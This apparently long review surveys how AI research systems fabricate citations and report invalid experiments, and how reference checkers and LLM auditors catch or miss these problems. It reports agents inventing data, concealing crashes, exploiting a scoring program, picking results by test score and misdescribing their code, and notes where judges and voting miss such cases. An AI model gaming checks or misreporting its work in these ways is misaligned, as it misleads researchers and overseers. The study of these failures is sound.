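In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 15 papers from each of five AI research systems, including their own. They looked up every reference in four academic databases, used a language model to examine near matches, and had people confirm each fabrication. All five systems ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the differences in fabrication come mainly from how each system gets its references.

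| System | Where its references come from | Fabricated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScientist | Model's memory | 42 of 201 | 20.9% |
| AI-Researcher | Model's memory | 21 of 222 | 9.5% |
| AutoResearchClaw | Database searches and a fixed list | 3 of 196 | 1.5% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | Database searches | 0 of 159 | 0% |
| ScientistOne | Database searches | 0 of 337 | 0% |

AutoResearchClaw's three fabricated citations were the same entry in three papers. The entry came from a human-compiled list of classic works and gave a real 2013 paper an informal title. Under a stricter definition of fabrication, it would count as a real work cited with wrong details.

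The developers of ScientistOne, the winning system, ran this audit, which is a reason for caution. But checking references requires little judgment, and the audit also found no fabricated references from a competing system, AI Scientist-v2, so retrieval probably does reduce fabrication. The samples are too small to show that either system never fabricates references. If references were independent, true fabrication rates of up to about 1% for ScientistOne and 2% for AI Scientist-v2 would be consistent with the results.

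One LLM reviewer did not clearly penalize fabricated citations. Meng and colleagues had ScholarPeer, an automated reviewer that can search the literature, rate the same papers from 1 to 10. Papers by DeepScientist and AI Scientist-v2 both averaged 2.5, although a fifth of DeepScientist's references were fabricated and none of AI Scientist-v2's were. AI-Researcher's papers averaged 3.4. The papers differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that ScholarPeer ignored the references, but its scores would not have helped anyone find the fabricated ones.

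The organizers of Agents4Science used a program to check references. It extracted each reference's title and other details, searched the web, and flagged the reference if it found no match. Bianchi and colleagues report that 111 of the 253 papers had no flagged references, so 142 (56%) had at least one.

That doesn't mean 56% of the papers contained fabricated references. Bianchi and colleagues don't report how often the program flagged valid references, and even a low rate would affect many papers. Suppose every paper had 40 references, all of them valid, and the program wrongly flagged 2% of valid references. The share of papers with at least one flag would then be

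$$1-0.98^{40}=55\%$$

which is almost exactly what the organizers found. Some of the flags were surely right, since authors themselves complained of fabricated references. But without the false-alarm rate, nobody can tell how many.

### Papers that human reviewers passed

Human reviewers miss fabricated references too. GPTZero, a company that sells a reference checker, scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Shmatko and colleagues list 100 references that the company's staff confirmed as fabricated, in about 1.1% of the papers. One paper contained 13 of them. At least three people had reviewed each paper, and NeurIPS had told reviewers to flag such references. Reviewers could have spotted some without a database, such as one that listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others".

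GPTZero also scanned 300 papers under review at ICLR 2026. Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* that the checker flagged 90 of them and that people confirmed a fabricated reference in 50. Each paper had three to five reviewers, most of whom had missed the fabrication. Only four of the 50 papers had an average rating of 6 or more, including two with an 8, so reviewers had scored most of them poorly for other reasons.

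ICLR ran its own check on all submissions. At least three people looked at each flagged paper, and the conference rejected those with confirmed fabrications without a full decision. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) reports 647 such papers, or 3.3% of valid submissions. GPTZero's figure was higher, at 50 in 300, or 17%. Its sample may not have been representative, and ICLR may have used a stricter standard, since it acted on nonexistent works and "egregiously incorrect" details.

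*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found fabricated references in nearly 300 papers from three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, with half of those papers coming from the most recent conference. In 2026, one of those conferences, ACL, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, after people confirmed that they cited nonexistent works.

The largest estimate of fabricated citations, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, is based on 111 million references. Some valid references don't match any database record, so the researchers counted only the increase in the share of unmatched references since language models became common. By August 2025, the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv and 0.27% in PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles. In a set of biology preprints, 85% of the fabricated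 references were still there after journal review and publication.

DeepScientist's rate of fabricated references is about 50 times the rate for arXiv papers, though Zhao and colleagues counted only references with nonexistent titles. The people who submitted the arXiv papers could have removed fabricated references first, whereas DeepScientist's papers were audited without that step.

Fabricated references are a useful warning sign in papers that people submit. The rate of fabricated references was 4.5 times as high among manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as among those they accepted. But if an AI system's paper has no fabricated references, that may only mean the system searches a database. In the ScientistOne audit, AI Scientist-v2 fabricated no references, but its papers often failed the other checks.

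### How a reference checker works

A checker first extracts each entry from the bibliography and splits it into fields such as title, authors, venue, year and identifier. Mistakes at this step can ruin an audit. İlter originally reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers were untraceable. The program had read the citations from PDFs and sometimes joined an identifier to the text after it. When İlter repeated the audit using the papers' source files, only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated, none of which the first audit had called untraceable.

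The checker then searches for the work. CiteTracer, which Li, Lin and Ma built, starts with its own store of verified references and then follows any link in the entry. Next it queries eight scholarly sources at once, and finally it searches the web. It stops once it confirms the reference. Searching several sources matters because no database covers everything. A query that fails for technical reasons should count as no answer rather than as evidence of fabrication.

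Next comes the comparison. CiteAudit's rule is

$$S=\prod_{k}\mathbf 1\left[m_k \text{ is consistent with } \hat m_k\right]$$

where $k$ runs over the title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year, $m_k$ is what the paper gives, and $\hat m_k$ is what the database gives. $S$ is 1 only if every field passes, so one wrong field is enough to call a reference fake. "Consistent" has to allow for initials, abbreviated venue names, and preprints that a journal later published. If the rules are too strict, the checker flags ordinary variations. If they are too loose, chimeric references get through: İlter's automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine in the survey papers.

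The checker's last step is to classify each reference. CiteAudit labels it real or fake. CiteTracer has a third verdict for cases that can't be resolved automatically, such as blog posts, nicknames, or page numbers that no database lists, so that a person can look at them. Forcing a choice between real and fake is risky because an unusual reference may be real. ICLR's checker, for example, flagged references to foreign-language papers whose titles the authors had translated into English.

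### False alarms

Shi and colleagues tested CiteAudit on two sets of references. They made the fakes in the first set by altering real references, for example by changing a keyword in the title or adding an author. The fakes in the second set came from actual manuscripts. Precision, the share of flagged references that were fake, fell from 0.947 on the first set to 0.749 on the second.

Most of the fall has a simple explanation. If a share $\pi$ of references is fake, and the checker flags a share $t$ of the fake ones and a share $f$ of the valid ones, then

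$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

Fabricated citations made up 41% of the first set but only 14% of the second. If the detection rate ($t=0.971$) and false-alarm rate ($f=0.038$) had stayed the same, precision would still have dropped to 0.81 because fabricated citations were rarer. Most of the remaining drop came from the rise in $f$ to 0.052.

Even 14% is far above the rate in most papers. With the error rates from the second set, precision would be about 83% on DeepScientist's papers but only 7% on a collection where 0.4% of references are fabricated, as on arXiv. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found a similar result in computing education, confirming 30 of 464 suspicious references (6.5%) as fabricated under deliberately strict criteria.

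The number of false alarms in a paper depends on the length of its bibliography. A checker with a false-alarm rate of $f$ wrongly flags, on average, $40f$ of 40 valid references.

| False-alarm rate | Valid references flagged, out of 40 | Chance of at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (assumed) | 0.8 | 55% |
| 3.3% (CiteTracer, reading reference files) | 1.3 | 74% |
| 5.2% (CiteAudit, second set) | 2.1 | 88% |
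| 6.8% (CiteTracer, reading PDFs) | 2.7 | 94% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent. They probably cluster in papers with unusual sources, so fewer papers would get a flag, but the average number of flags per paper would be the same. A program that rejected every paper with a flagged reference would still reject a large share of honest papers. At CiteAudit's false-positive rate, an AI research system that deleted every flagged reference would lose about two valid references per paper.

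In its best-known result, CiteTracer flagged 796 of 807 fabricated references from the rejected ICLR papers and marked the other 11 as unresolved. That set contained no valid references, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. A test with both valid and altered references provides better evidence. CiteTracer flagged all but two of the 1,156 altered references and wrongly flagged 34 of the 1,023 valid ones. GPT-5.5 came fairly close, flagging 97% of the altered references and wrongly flagging 60 valid ones. Li, Lin and Ma designed the test around the same categories of error that their checker uses, which may have favored it.

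GPTZero's checker did worse on Shi and colleagues' second set, where it found 72% of the fakes and flagged 47% of valid references. People confirmed each case at NeurIPS, so the checker's false alarms don't undermine those findings. Its misses suggest the real number at NeurIPS was higher than 100, though some of the fakes in the test had smaller errors than the company tries to catch.

### Why support is harder to check

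A program can check that a work exists by comparing a few short fields with a database record, and the answer is the same wherever the paper cites the work. To check that the work supports a claim, the program has to identify the claim, obtain the full text, which may be behind a paywall, find the relevant passage, and decide whether it backs the claim. For example, a paper might say that a method "improves accuracy" and cite a study that found an improvement on two of five datasets. The study exists and the citation details are correct, but experts could disagree about whether it supports the sentence.

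Checking that cited works support a paper's claims takes much more work than checking that they exist. For a bibliography of 40 items, checking existence takes 40 lookups. If the paper cites those works 60 times in total and each work is 15 pages long, checking support takes 60 judgments and up to 600 pages of reading.

Some programs check citations without reading the full text of the cited papers. The SurGE benchmark judges citations from titles and abstracts, according to Zhang and colleagues. ScientistOne reads full papers while planning its research, but it checks the finished text's claims about cited works only against their abstracts. A program can't use an abstract to confirm a claim about a number in a table or a detail of the method.

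Reading the cited papers helps a system find citation errors, but not enough to match tools that check whether references exist. Skepthical, which downloads cited papers, found only about half of the planted citation errors, while CiteTracer found nearly all the altered references in its own test. The gap is large, though the two tests are too different for an exact comparison.

Neither the Agents4Science check nor the ScientistOne audit measured how often AI-generated papers cite real works for claims those works don't support. ScientistOne's zero out of 337 means only that the cited works exist and their details are right, not that the citations are appropriate.

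Checking only that cited papers exist could make unsupported citations more common. If a research system has to remove every fabricated reference, the easiest fix is to keep the sentence and substitute the closest real paper. The new reference passes the check, but the claim may have no more support than before, and the problem is harder to find. The system could avoid this by deleting the claim, or by searching again for evidence and rewriting the claim to match, but a checker that only looks up references can't detect whether it did.

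## Invalid experimental runs behind finished papers

An AI system can get every reference right and still report an experiment that doesn't support its results. The experiment is invalid even if the program finished without an error, but it can still lead to a tidy paper if the output files look normal.

### Ways a run can be invalid

In the simplest case, the finished paper leaves out a crash. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an AI system reproduce well-known machine-learning papers, including one on PPO, an algorithm that learns by trial and error. All nine runs on continuous tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk, crashed. The system still reported success on continuous tasks, based on a much simpler game whose only moves are left and right.

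A system can also invent its data. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a machine sensor file that had column names but no readings. The model reported loading 2,400 rows, gave a bearing temperature of 62.3°C, and drew up a maintenance schedule for four machines that weren't in the file. *PRBench* (2026) reports that in physics this tends to happen when a simulation crashes or runs too slowly, and the agent fills the output file with fixed numbers or a hand-fitted curve instead of finding the problem.

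Agents sometimes invent only part of the data. In a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent was pooling the results of earlier studies but couldn't read one study's tables, which were images. It calculated the missing weight gains from an assumed baseline, then reported effects with 95% confidence intervals, even though some of the numbers behind them had never been measured. The paper calls such cases rare.

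*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes papers with extra experiments that never took place, even though the developers had told the writing agent not to include any. These invented experiments were often in the analysis sections, where a reviewer is less likely to question them than in the main results.

An experiment can also run, but not as planned. When Yu and colleagues' system tried to reproduce PEGASUS, a model for summarizing text, it couldn't download the pretrained version, so it trained a new one from scratch on 50,000 examples. The new model did 32% worse than BERT, an older model. This result contradicted the original paper's conclusion without testing it.

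Experimental code can also exploit the program that scores it. In the ScientistOne audit, one task was to arrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. Meng and colleagues found that code from three of the five systems put values into the wrong columns to raise the score. The scoring program counted rows and characters but did not check whether values were still in the right columns.

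A reported number may be real but belong to another experiment. In one paper, AI Scientist-v2 reported a score of 25.39 for a program that had scored 22.79. The higher number came from a side experiment with part of the method removed. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, manually traced 256 numbers from 18 AI-generated papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only searched the files for each number would have accepted 87–95% of these errors.

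Finally, the code may implement a different method from the one the paper describes. A paper by AutoResearchClaw introduced "STAR", a scheduling method that used a quick cost estimate to avoid running a full simulation at each step. The code ran the full simulation every time. The code's score was within about 3% of the reported score, so checking the score alone would have given little sign of the mismatch.

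### Running the code again

Meng and colleagues audited 75 papers on five computer-systems problems, such as moving data between clouds cheaply. Each AI system wrote three papers on each problem. Every problem has an official scoring program, so the researchers could rerun each paper's code and compare the result with the published score.

An LLM extracted the score from the paper, and a program did the comparison. With $\bar s$ for the average of five new runs and $\sigma$ for their standard deviation, the largest difference allowed was

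$$\max\left(1\%,\ \frac{3\sigma}{\lvert\bar s\rvert}\right)$$

If the new runs averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a reported score of 101 would pass and 102 would fail. The researchers left out one problem because its score depends on the computer's speed, so this check covers 12 of each system's 15 papers. The other two checks in the table cover all 15.

| System | Score reproduced | Code broke the task's rules | Code matched the method section |
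|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 (42%) | 10 of 15 | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 (42%) | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 (92%) | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 (75%) | 1 of 15 | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 (100%) | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 (93%) |

The two 42% figures don't mean that the systems invented the rest of their scores. AutoResearchClaw writes programs in several files, but the benchmark is designed for single-file programs. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs crashed in the audit because their helper files were missing, but they may have run properly the first time. Other failures came from random variation or a slightly different version of the scoring program.

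AI Scientist-v2's results are even harder to interpret. Its developers built it to train machine-learning models, so Meng and colleagues had to rewrite many of its instructions. They also changed how it chose its final program but didn't have it rewrite the papers, so the audited code differed from the program described in the paper in all 15 cases. They advise against comparing it with the other systems on the last two columns, but consider its score results valid. However, a paper about one program could easily report a score that another program doesn't reproduce.

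The systems clearly caused some of the errors themselves. DeepScientist's only failure was a paper that treated lower scores as worse when they were better, so the worst result looked like the best. An AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of about 1.5 million on a scale from 0 to 1 because it had substituted its own measure.

Reported scores can also be slightly wrong without being fabricated. Across all the papers, including those on the problem left out of the table, 13 reported a score that simply differed from the new runs. In nine of them, the gap was under 5% and always in the paper's favor. Random errors would go both ways, but a system that tries many versions and reports the best result will tend to report a score that is too high.

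### Comparing the code with the paper

The other two checks relied on the judgment of an LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which compared each program with the task's rules and, separately, with the paper's method section. Each verdict was the majority result of several runs. The method section could leave out minor details but could not describe a fundamentally different algorithm. ScientistOne's one failure was a paper that claimed an LLM guided the search for solutions, when the code followed fixed routing rules and never called an LLM.

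People reviewed every failure flagged by the score and rule checks and removed a few false alarms. For the method check, they reviewed only a sample and left the LLM's verdicts uncorrected, so the 20–80% range for the four competing systems is less certain than the score results. The LLM that did the method check had written all the papers and code, and it may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes.

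Nobody measured how many failures the checks missed, but at least two are known. Three systems produced code that used the column trick, but only AI-Researcher's paper received the three votes out of five needed to count as a violation. DeepScientist's paper received two votes and ScientistOne's received one. The table therefore shows zero for ScientistOne, even though the code behind one of its papers exploited the scoring program.

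Majority voting can make such misses more common. If each of five independent judgments catches a violation with probability $p$, the chance that at least three do is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

Voting raises the detection rate to 94% when $p$ is 0.8, but lowers it to 32% when $p$ is 0.4. A single vote could instead be enough to send the code to a person, though this would cause more false alarms.

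ScholarPeer, an automated reviewer, ranked the five systems in the same order as the method check, with average scores from 4.5 for ScientistOne to 1.9 for AutoResearchClaw. But DeepScientist and AI Scientist-v2 tied, although 92% of one system's scores reproduced and only 42% of the other's did. Because there are only five systems and they differ in many ways, the matching order is weak evidence that ScholarPeer could detect a mismatch between paper and code.

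### An early test of the AI Scientist

The first version of the AI Scientist made cruder mistakes. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) used it with GPT-4o to look for ways to make recommendation software use less energy. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers.

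One of the seven was about e-fold cross-validation, which saves computation by testing a model on fewer parts of the data. The experiment was meant to compare two, three, four and five parts, but the AI Scientist's code always used two. It also didn't rerun the standard method for comparison. The new method appeared to outperform the standard one, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because e-fold cross-validation can only save energy.

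The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, but it missed the serious flaws. It often complained that the research used only one small dataset, which the researchers had chosen themselves. The reviewer also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that a conference had accepted, so its rejections are weak evidence that it could recognize a bad experiment.

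The test covered one topic, one dataset and one starting program, so it is now mainly a record of how these systems began. The five crashes were less harmful than the errors in the finished papers, because the crashed runs produced no papers.

### Experiments that finish without an error

Programs report an exit code when they stop, and a code of 0 normally means that nothing went wrong. Yu and colleagues tested whether this is a good sign that an experiment is valid. Their system reproduced 30 well-known machine-learning methods and had a "robust execution rate" of 93%, but 17 of the 30 runs had at least one of five problems:

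| Problem | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing datasets or comparisons | 16 | 4 of 12 planned tests of an image generator completed |
| Undisclosed change of protocol | 6 | PEGASUS trained from scratch |
| Core method or comparison missing | 5 | The older method never run, so a claimed speedup went untested |
| Conclusion reversed at small scale | 4 | A smaller version of an image model beat the full one |
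| Result saved under the wrong name | 2 | "acc" instead of "accuracy" |

The last problem is only a naming error, and both runs with it had other problems too, so leaving it out doesn't change the total of 17. But five of the 17 had nothing worse than missing results or a wrong name. The other 12, or 40% of all runs, had a changed protocol, a missing part of the method or a reversed conclusion.

Even the 40% figure is uncertain, because an LLM reviewed the runs and a program assigned the categories by searching for phrases such as "from scratch" and "time budget". An honest report that a simple method beat a complicated one could therefore get the same label as a misleading report. Some problems also came from the limits of the test. The published example task allows 18 hours on a laptop graphics card and asks for a scaled-down version of the original experiment, so leaving out a large dataset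 may have been unavoidable.

On the other hand, the system worked under written requirements for each experiment and had its results checked against them. An agent without those safeguards might do worse.

### Tasks that tempt an agent to cheat

Yang and colleagues studied what agents do when a task can't be completed honestly. They wrote 33 tasks with 11 kinds of trap, such as an empty data file or a required online service that the agent had no key for. Seven models attempted each task, for a total of 231 runs. The researchers labeled 36 runs (15.6%) as misconduct. Another 43 contained flawed work but no misconduct, bringing the total to 79 runs (34.2%).

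Four kinds of trap accounted for 61 of those 79 runs: missing data, broken constraints, missing steps in a procedure, and correlations that looked like causes. The rate for the other seven kinds was 12%. No model peeked at test data or reported only its favorable measures. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on which traps the researchers chose. Cases of misconduct also varied by model, from one in 33 tasks for Claude to 12 for Kimi.

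The original instructions forbade agents to stop early or report failure. Yang and colleagues removed this pressure from the missing-data tasks and ran them again:

| Missing-data tasks, 63 runs each | With pressure | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent made up data | 36 (57%) | 35 (56%) |
| Agent made up data and didn't disclose it | 13 (21%) | 2 (3%) |

The pressure hardly affected whether agents made up data, but it greatly affected whether they admitted it. This matters because a reviewer who has only the paper can at least see fake data that is disclosed there. However, agents often mentioned a limitation in one section and left the main findings unchanged.

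Yang and colleagues also write that every model made up data in all the missing-data tasks, but the table shows that agents did so in only just over half the runs. The researchers labeled the runs themselves, using checklists written in advance, and didn't measure how well the labelers agreed.

An LLM given the same labeling task was less than 85% accurate, even with the checklists and a full record of the run. If the aim was only to spot outright misconduct, a program that never flagged anything would have been right 84% of the time.

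### Results with newer models

Newer models still produce invalid runs, but the best one produces far fewer. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems, and an LLM judge checked the integrity of their papers and files. It failed 114 of the 135 submissions. In 85 submissions it found numbers that contradicted the evidence, and in 68 it found false claims of completed work. Six agents, including those running on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, failed on all 15 problems, while GPT-6 Astra failed on four.

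A submission had to meet every criterion to pass. Claude Opus 4.8 met 65% of the individual criteria but did not pass on any problem. Even a careful system can fail often under this rule. A system that meets each of ten independent criteria 95% of the time will meet all ten only about 60% of the time.

The failure rate also depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model, from a different company, check 30 of the submissions. It ranked the agents' developers in the same order as the first judge but passed twice as many submissions.

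### Why the rates can't be compared directly

The studies counted different things:

| Papers or runs | Problem | Count |
|---|---|---|
| First AI Scientist, experiments | Failed to run | 5 of 12 |
| First AI Scientist, finished papers | Wrong or invented numbers | 4 of 7 |
| ScientistOne audit, papers | Score didn't reproduce | 18 of 60 |
| ScientistOne audit, papers | Code didn't match the method section | 36 of 75 |
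| Reproductions of known methods | Any of five problems | 17 of 30 |
| Runs on tasks with traps | Misconduct or flawed work | 79 of 231 |
| Submissions on open problems | At least one integrity criterion failed | 114 of 135 |

The tasks differed as much as the problems did. An agent that misbehaves in 34% of trap tasks will do so less often in ordinary research if most tasks can be completed honestly. If one task in ten contained such a trap and the agent behaved properly in the rest, the overall rate would be 3.4%. Reproducing a known paper may also create different incentives from writing a new one, since the expected result is known in advance.

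The models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra, and the judges were people in some cases and LLMs in others. Because of these differences, neither the lower failure rates in some newer studies nor the 114 failures in 135 show whether AI research has become more or less reliable. A fair comparison would give old and new systems the same tasks and have the same people check the results.

The share of a system's finished papers that contain an invalid run would best indicate how often a paper-only review will face one. The FARS reviews come closest to measuring this, because people checked ordinary output against code and logs. Tang and colleagues count fabricated results in 21 of the 282 reviews, or 7%, but that includes only the cases reviewers noticed.

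## Reviewing the code and logs along with the paper

The people who reviewed the FARS papers had the code and logs, but LLM reviewers usually have only the manuscript. For some invalid runs, access to the code and logs matters more than how capable the reviewer is.

### Why a paper can hide an invalid run

Suppose two AI systems write identical papers that report 91% accuracy. One system measured that figure, while the other typed it into its results file after its experiment crashed. A reviewer that reads only the papers has no basis for judging them differently.

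This puts a limit on every paper-only review. Let $P(m)$ be the share of valid runs that lead to manuscript $m$, and $Q(m)$ the share of invalid runs that lead to it. The highest balanced accuracy that any reviewer can reach in separating valid from invalid runs is

$$\mathrm{BA}_{\max}=\frac12+\frac14\sum_m\lvert P(m)-Q(m)\rvert$$

The sum is 0 if valid and invalid runs lead to the same mix of manuscripts, in which case the best reviewer can only guess, and 2 if they never lead to the same manuscript, in which case a perfect reviewer is possible. If 30% of invalid runs leave a visible sign in the manuscript, such as an impossible number, and the rest lead to the same mix of manuscripts as valid runs, the limit is 0.65. A better model may notice more of these signs, but raising the limit requires evidence beyond the manuscript.

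### The same audit with and without artifacts

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, measured how much that evidence helps. They invented a research problem so that no model could have memorized it. The task is to sort sequences of colored shapes by a hidden rule, such as accepting a sequence only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red. They gave the problem to Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2 and tested for four pitfalls:

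| Pitfall | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Offer 20 datasets of varying difficulty and ask for four | Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four listed; AI Scientist-v2 favored easy ones when it saw the best known scores |
| Training on test data | Secretly flip 20% or 30% of the labels, which caps honest accuracy at about 80% or 70% | No clear sign of it, but both systems used undisclosed subsets or made-up datasets |
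| Reporting only the flattering measure | Make two equally valid measures disagree | No sign of deliberate choice, but the order of the measures in the prompt affected Agent Laboratory |
| Choosing results by their test scores | Reverse the test scores of five candidate experiments | Both systems shifted toward candidates with high test scores |

The made-up datasets show how a paper can hide a problem. The preprint *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports that AI Scientist-v2 replaced or cut down the data in five of 20 runs. In four of those runs it reported accuracy between 97% and 100%, although with the flipped labels, an honest result could be no higher than 70% or 80%. A reviewer who didn't know about the flipped labels would see a method that worked very well.

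Choosing results by their test scores is also hard to detect from a paper. After Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores, the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. AI Scientist-v2 picked that candidate in 49% of trials, and in none before the reversal. A paper about the chosen candidate could report its test score accurately without mentioning the other four.

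Luo and colleagues then added a fifth pitfall, undisclosed changes to the dataset, and built an LLM auditor with a separate set of instructions for each pitfall. Half of the test cases contained the pitfall, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The auditor was right in 53.7% of cases when it had only the paper and the task description, and in 81.5% when it also had the code and logs.

The F1 score rose from 0.42 to 0.81. If $t$ is the share of flawed cases that the auditor flags and $f$ the share of sound ones, then in a balanced set

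$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1+t-f}{2},\qquad F_1=\frac{2t}{1+t+f}$$

Solving for the two rates suggests that the auditor flagged roughly 34% of flawed cases and 26% of sound ones when it had only the paper, and roughly 79% and 16% when it also had the artifacts.

The size of the improvement depends partly on how the researchers built the cases. The two systems chose easy benchmarks and selected results by test score on their own, but data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent. Luo and colleagues therefore planted them by editing the code, results or logs of ordinary projects. If an edit left the manuscript unchanged, a paper-only audit could not have found it. The preprint, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the auditor and 200 cases per pitfall, reports the accuracy for each:

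| Pitfall | How it arose | Paper alone | With code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Naturally | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Choosing results by test score | Naturally | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Training on test data | Planted | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing measures | Planted | 49.0% | 73.5% |

Adding the code and logs raised accuracy by about 16 points for the natural pitfalls and 30 points for the planted ones. The published gain of 28 points may therefore be too high for mistakes that AI systems make on their own. But accuracy on the natural pitfalls was also close to chance when the audit used only the paper, so the main finding doesn't depend on the planted ones.

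The auditor also knew which pitfall to look for, and a reviewer without that instruction would probably miss more. Luo and colleagues warn against treating the auditor as general-purpose. They didn't test code and logs separately, though the two presumably help with different problems. For example, code can show that test data leaked into training, and logs can show that a system discarded four other candidates.

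Access to code and logs also helps with reviewing human-written papers. In Kim and colleagues' study, one scientist credited Gemini with finding a bias in the code that no reviewer could have found from the manuscript. When reviewing another paper, Gemini questioned whether the code detected a feature of genetic data as the text described.

### What an LLM judge found in an agent's files

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops. Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried out experiments for ten of them, and an LLM reviewer, MLR-Judge, read the results along with the execution logs. In eight of the ten tasks, MLR-Judge found that the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data.

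Judging from the execution logs, this probably happened because the agent often generated plausible numbers and carried on when an experiment crashed or a software package was missing, even when its instructions forbade this. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the rate precisely (the true figure could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%), and the model dates from early 2025.

Chen and colleagues also gave human reviewers the papers and code, but the reviewers mostly read the papers. They caught some fabrications because the results made no sense, such as a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored about 0.5. MLR-Judge found more cases by inspecting the code and logs. Giving reviewers these files doesn't help much if they don't open them. Claude Code had a similar problem in the planted-error tests, where it wrote no scripts unless its instructions prompted it to.

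In a separate analysis, people confirmed faked results in more than half of the ten papers from each of two systems, AI Scientist-v2 and Chen and colleagues' own MLR-Agent. They checked only problems that LLM judges had already flagged, so it doesn't show how many problems the judges missed.

### Does MLR-Judge match experts?

Chen and colleagues say that MLR-Judge agrees with a human reviewer almost as closely as two human reviewers agree with each other. Two of ten experts reviewed each paper. For each paper, the researchers measured the gap between the two experts' scores and the gap between MLR-Judge's score and each expert's. The difference between the two sets of gaps was not statistically significant on any of five criteria.

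The gaps between MLR-Judge's scores and experts' scores could still differ from the gaps between experts, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. If MLR-Judge's gaps were 50% larger and the differences in scores were roughly normal, a study of 30 papers would miss this about half the time, and a study of ten papers would miss it about 80% of the time.

To show equivalence, the researchers would have to decide in advance how much extra disagreement is acceptable. With $\bar D_{LH}$ for the average gap between the LLM and a human, $\bar D_{HH}$ for the average gap between two humans, and $\delta$ for the largest acceptable difference, they would then need to show that

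$$\text{upper confidence limit of }\left(\bar D_{LH}-\bar D_{HH}\right)<\delta$$

If $\delta$ were half a point, an interval from −0.2 to 0.3 would support the claim, and an interval from −0.5 to 1.2 would be inconclusive. Both intervals include zero, so neither difference would be statistically significant.

Close agreement with these experts might not be desirable. They gave the papers an average soundness score of 4.42 out of 10, while MLR-Judge gave 3.73. If MLR-Judge scored lower because it found fabrications that the experts missed, matching their scores more closely would have made it a worse reviewer.

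A more serious problem is that MLR-Judge averages the scores of two models, which can disagree completely. Their overall scores for AI Scientist-v2 and MLR-Agent, averaged over ten tasks, were:

| Judge | AI Scientist-v2 | MLR-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Average | 4.25 | 3.95 |

The two systems have similar average scores, but each judge scored a different one much higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also ran MLR-Agent's experiments, so it may have favored its own work. Or it may have missed fabricated data that Gemini detected. Two judges can still disagree when they have the code and logs.

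With a detailed checklist, a judge relies less on an overall impression. Zhang and colleagues' survey of evaluation methods lists *MLR-Bench* and the end-to-end tasks in *AstaBench* (2025), a collection of tests for research agents, among the benchmarks that check steps of the research as well as its outcome. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* that their system met 416 of 507 requirements (82%) but completed only four of 40 tasks in full. It most often missed requirements that a paper can leave out and still look finished, such as repeated runs, the specified measures, and ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see whether they matter.

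### Reading, re-running and fixed checks

An LLM can read the code and logs and judge whether they support the paper. A program can rerun the code, or apply fixed rules such as checking that each number in the report matches its source file. Dong compared all three methods on small research reports, half of which contained a planted fault.

The fixed checks missed the errors that were the same in all the files, and the LLM caught most of those. Re-running the code missed only four of the 74 faulty reports, all because the error was too small for the comparison to detect. The fixed checks flagged none of the 74 clean reports, but the LLM flagged 12. Eight of those did contain accidental defects, and the other four were false alarms.

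Re-running did well partly because Dong put the errors in the reported results rather than in the code. If the code trains a model on its test data, re-running it will give the same inflated score. A reproduced score also doesn't show that the code matches the paper, as DeepScientist's results in Meng and colleagues' audit illustrate.

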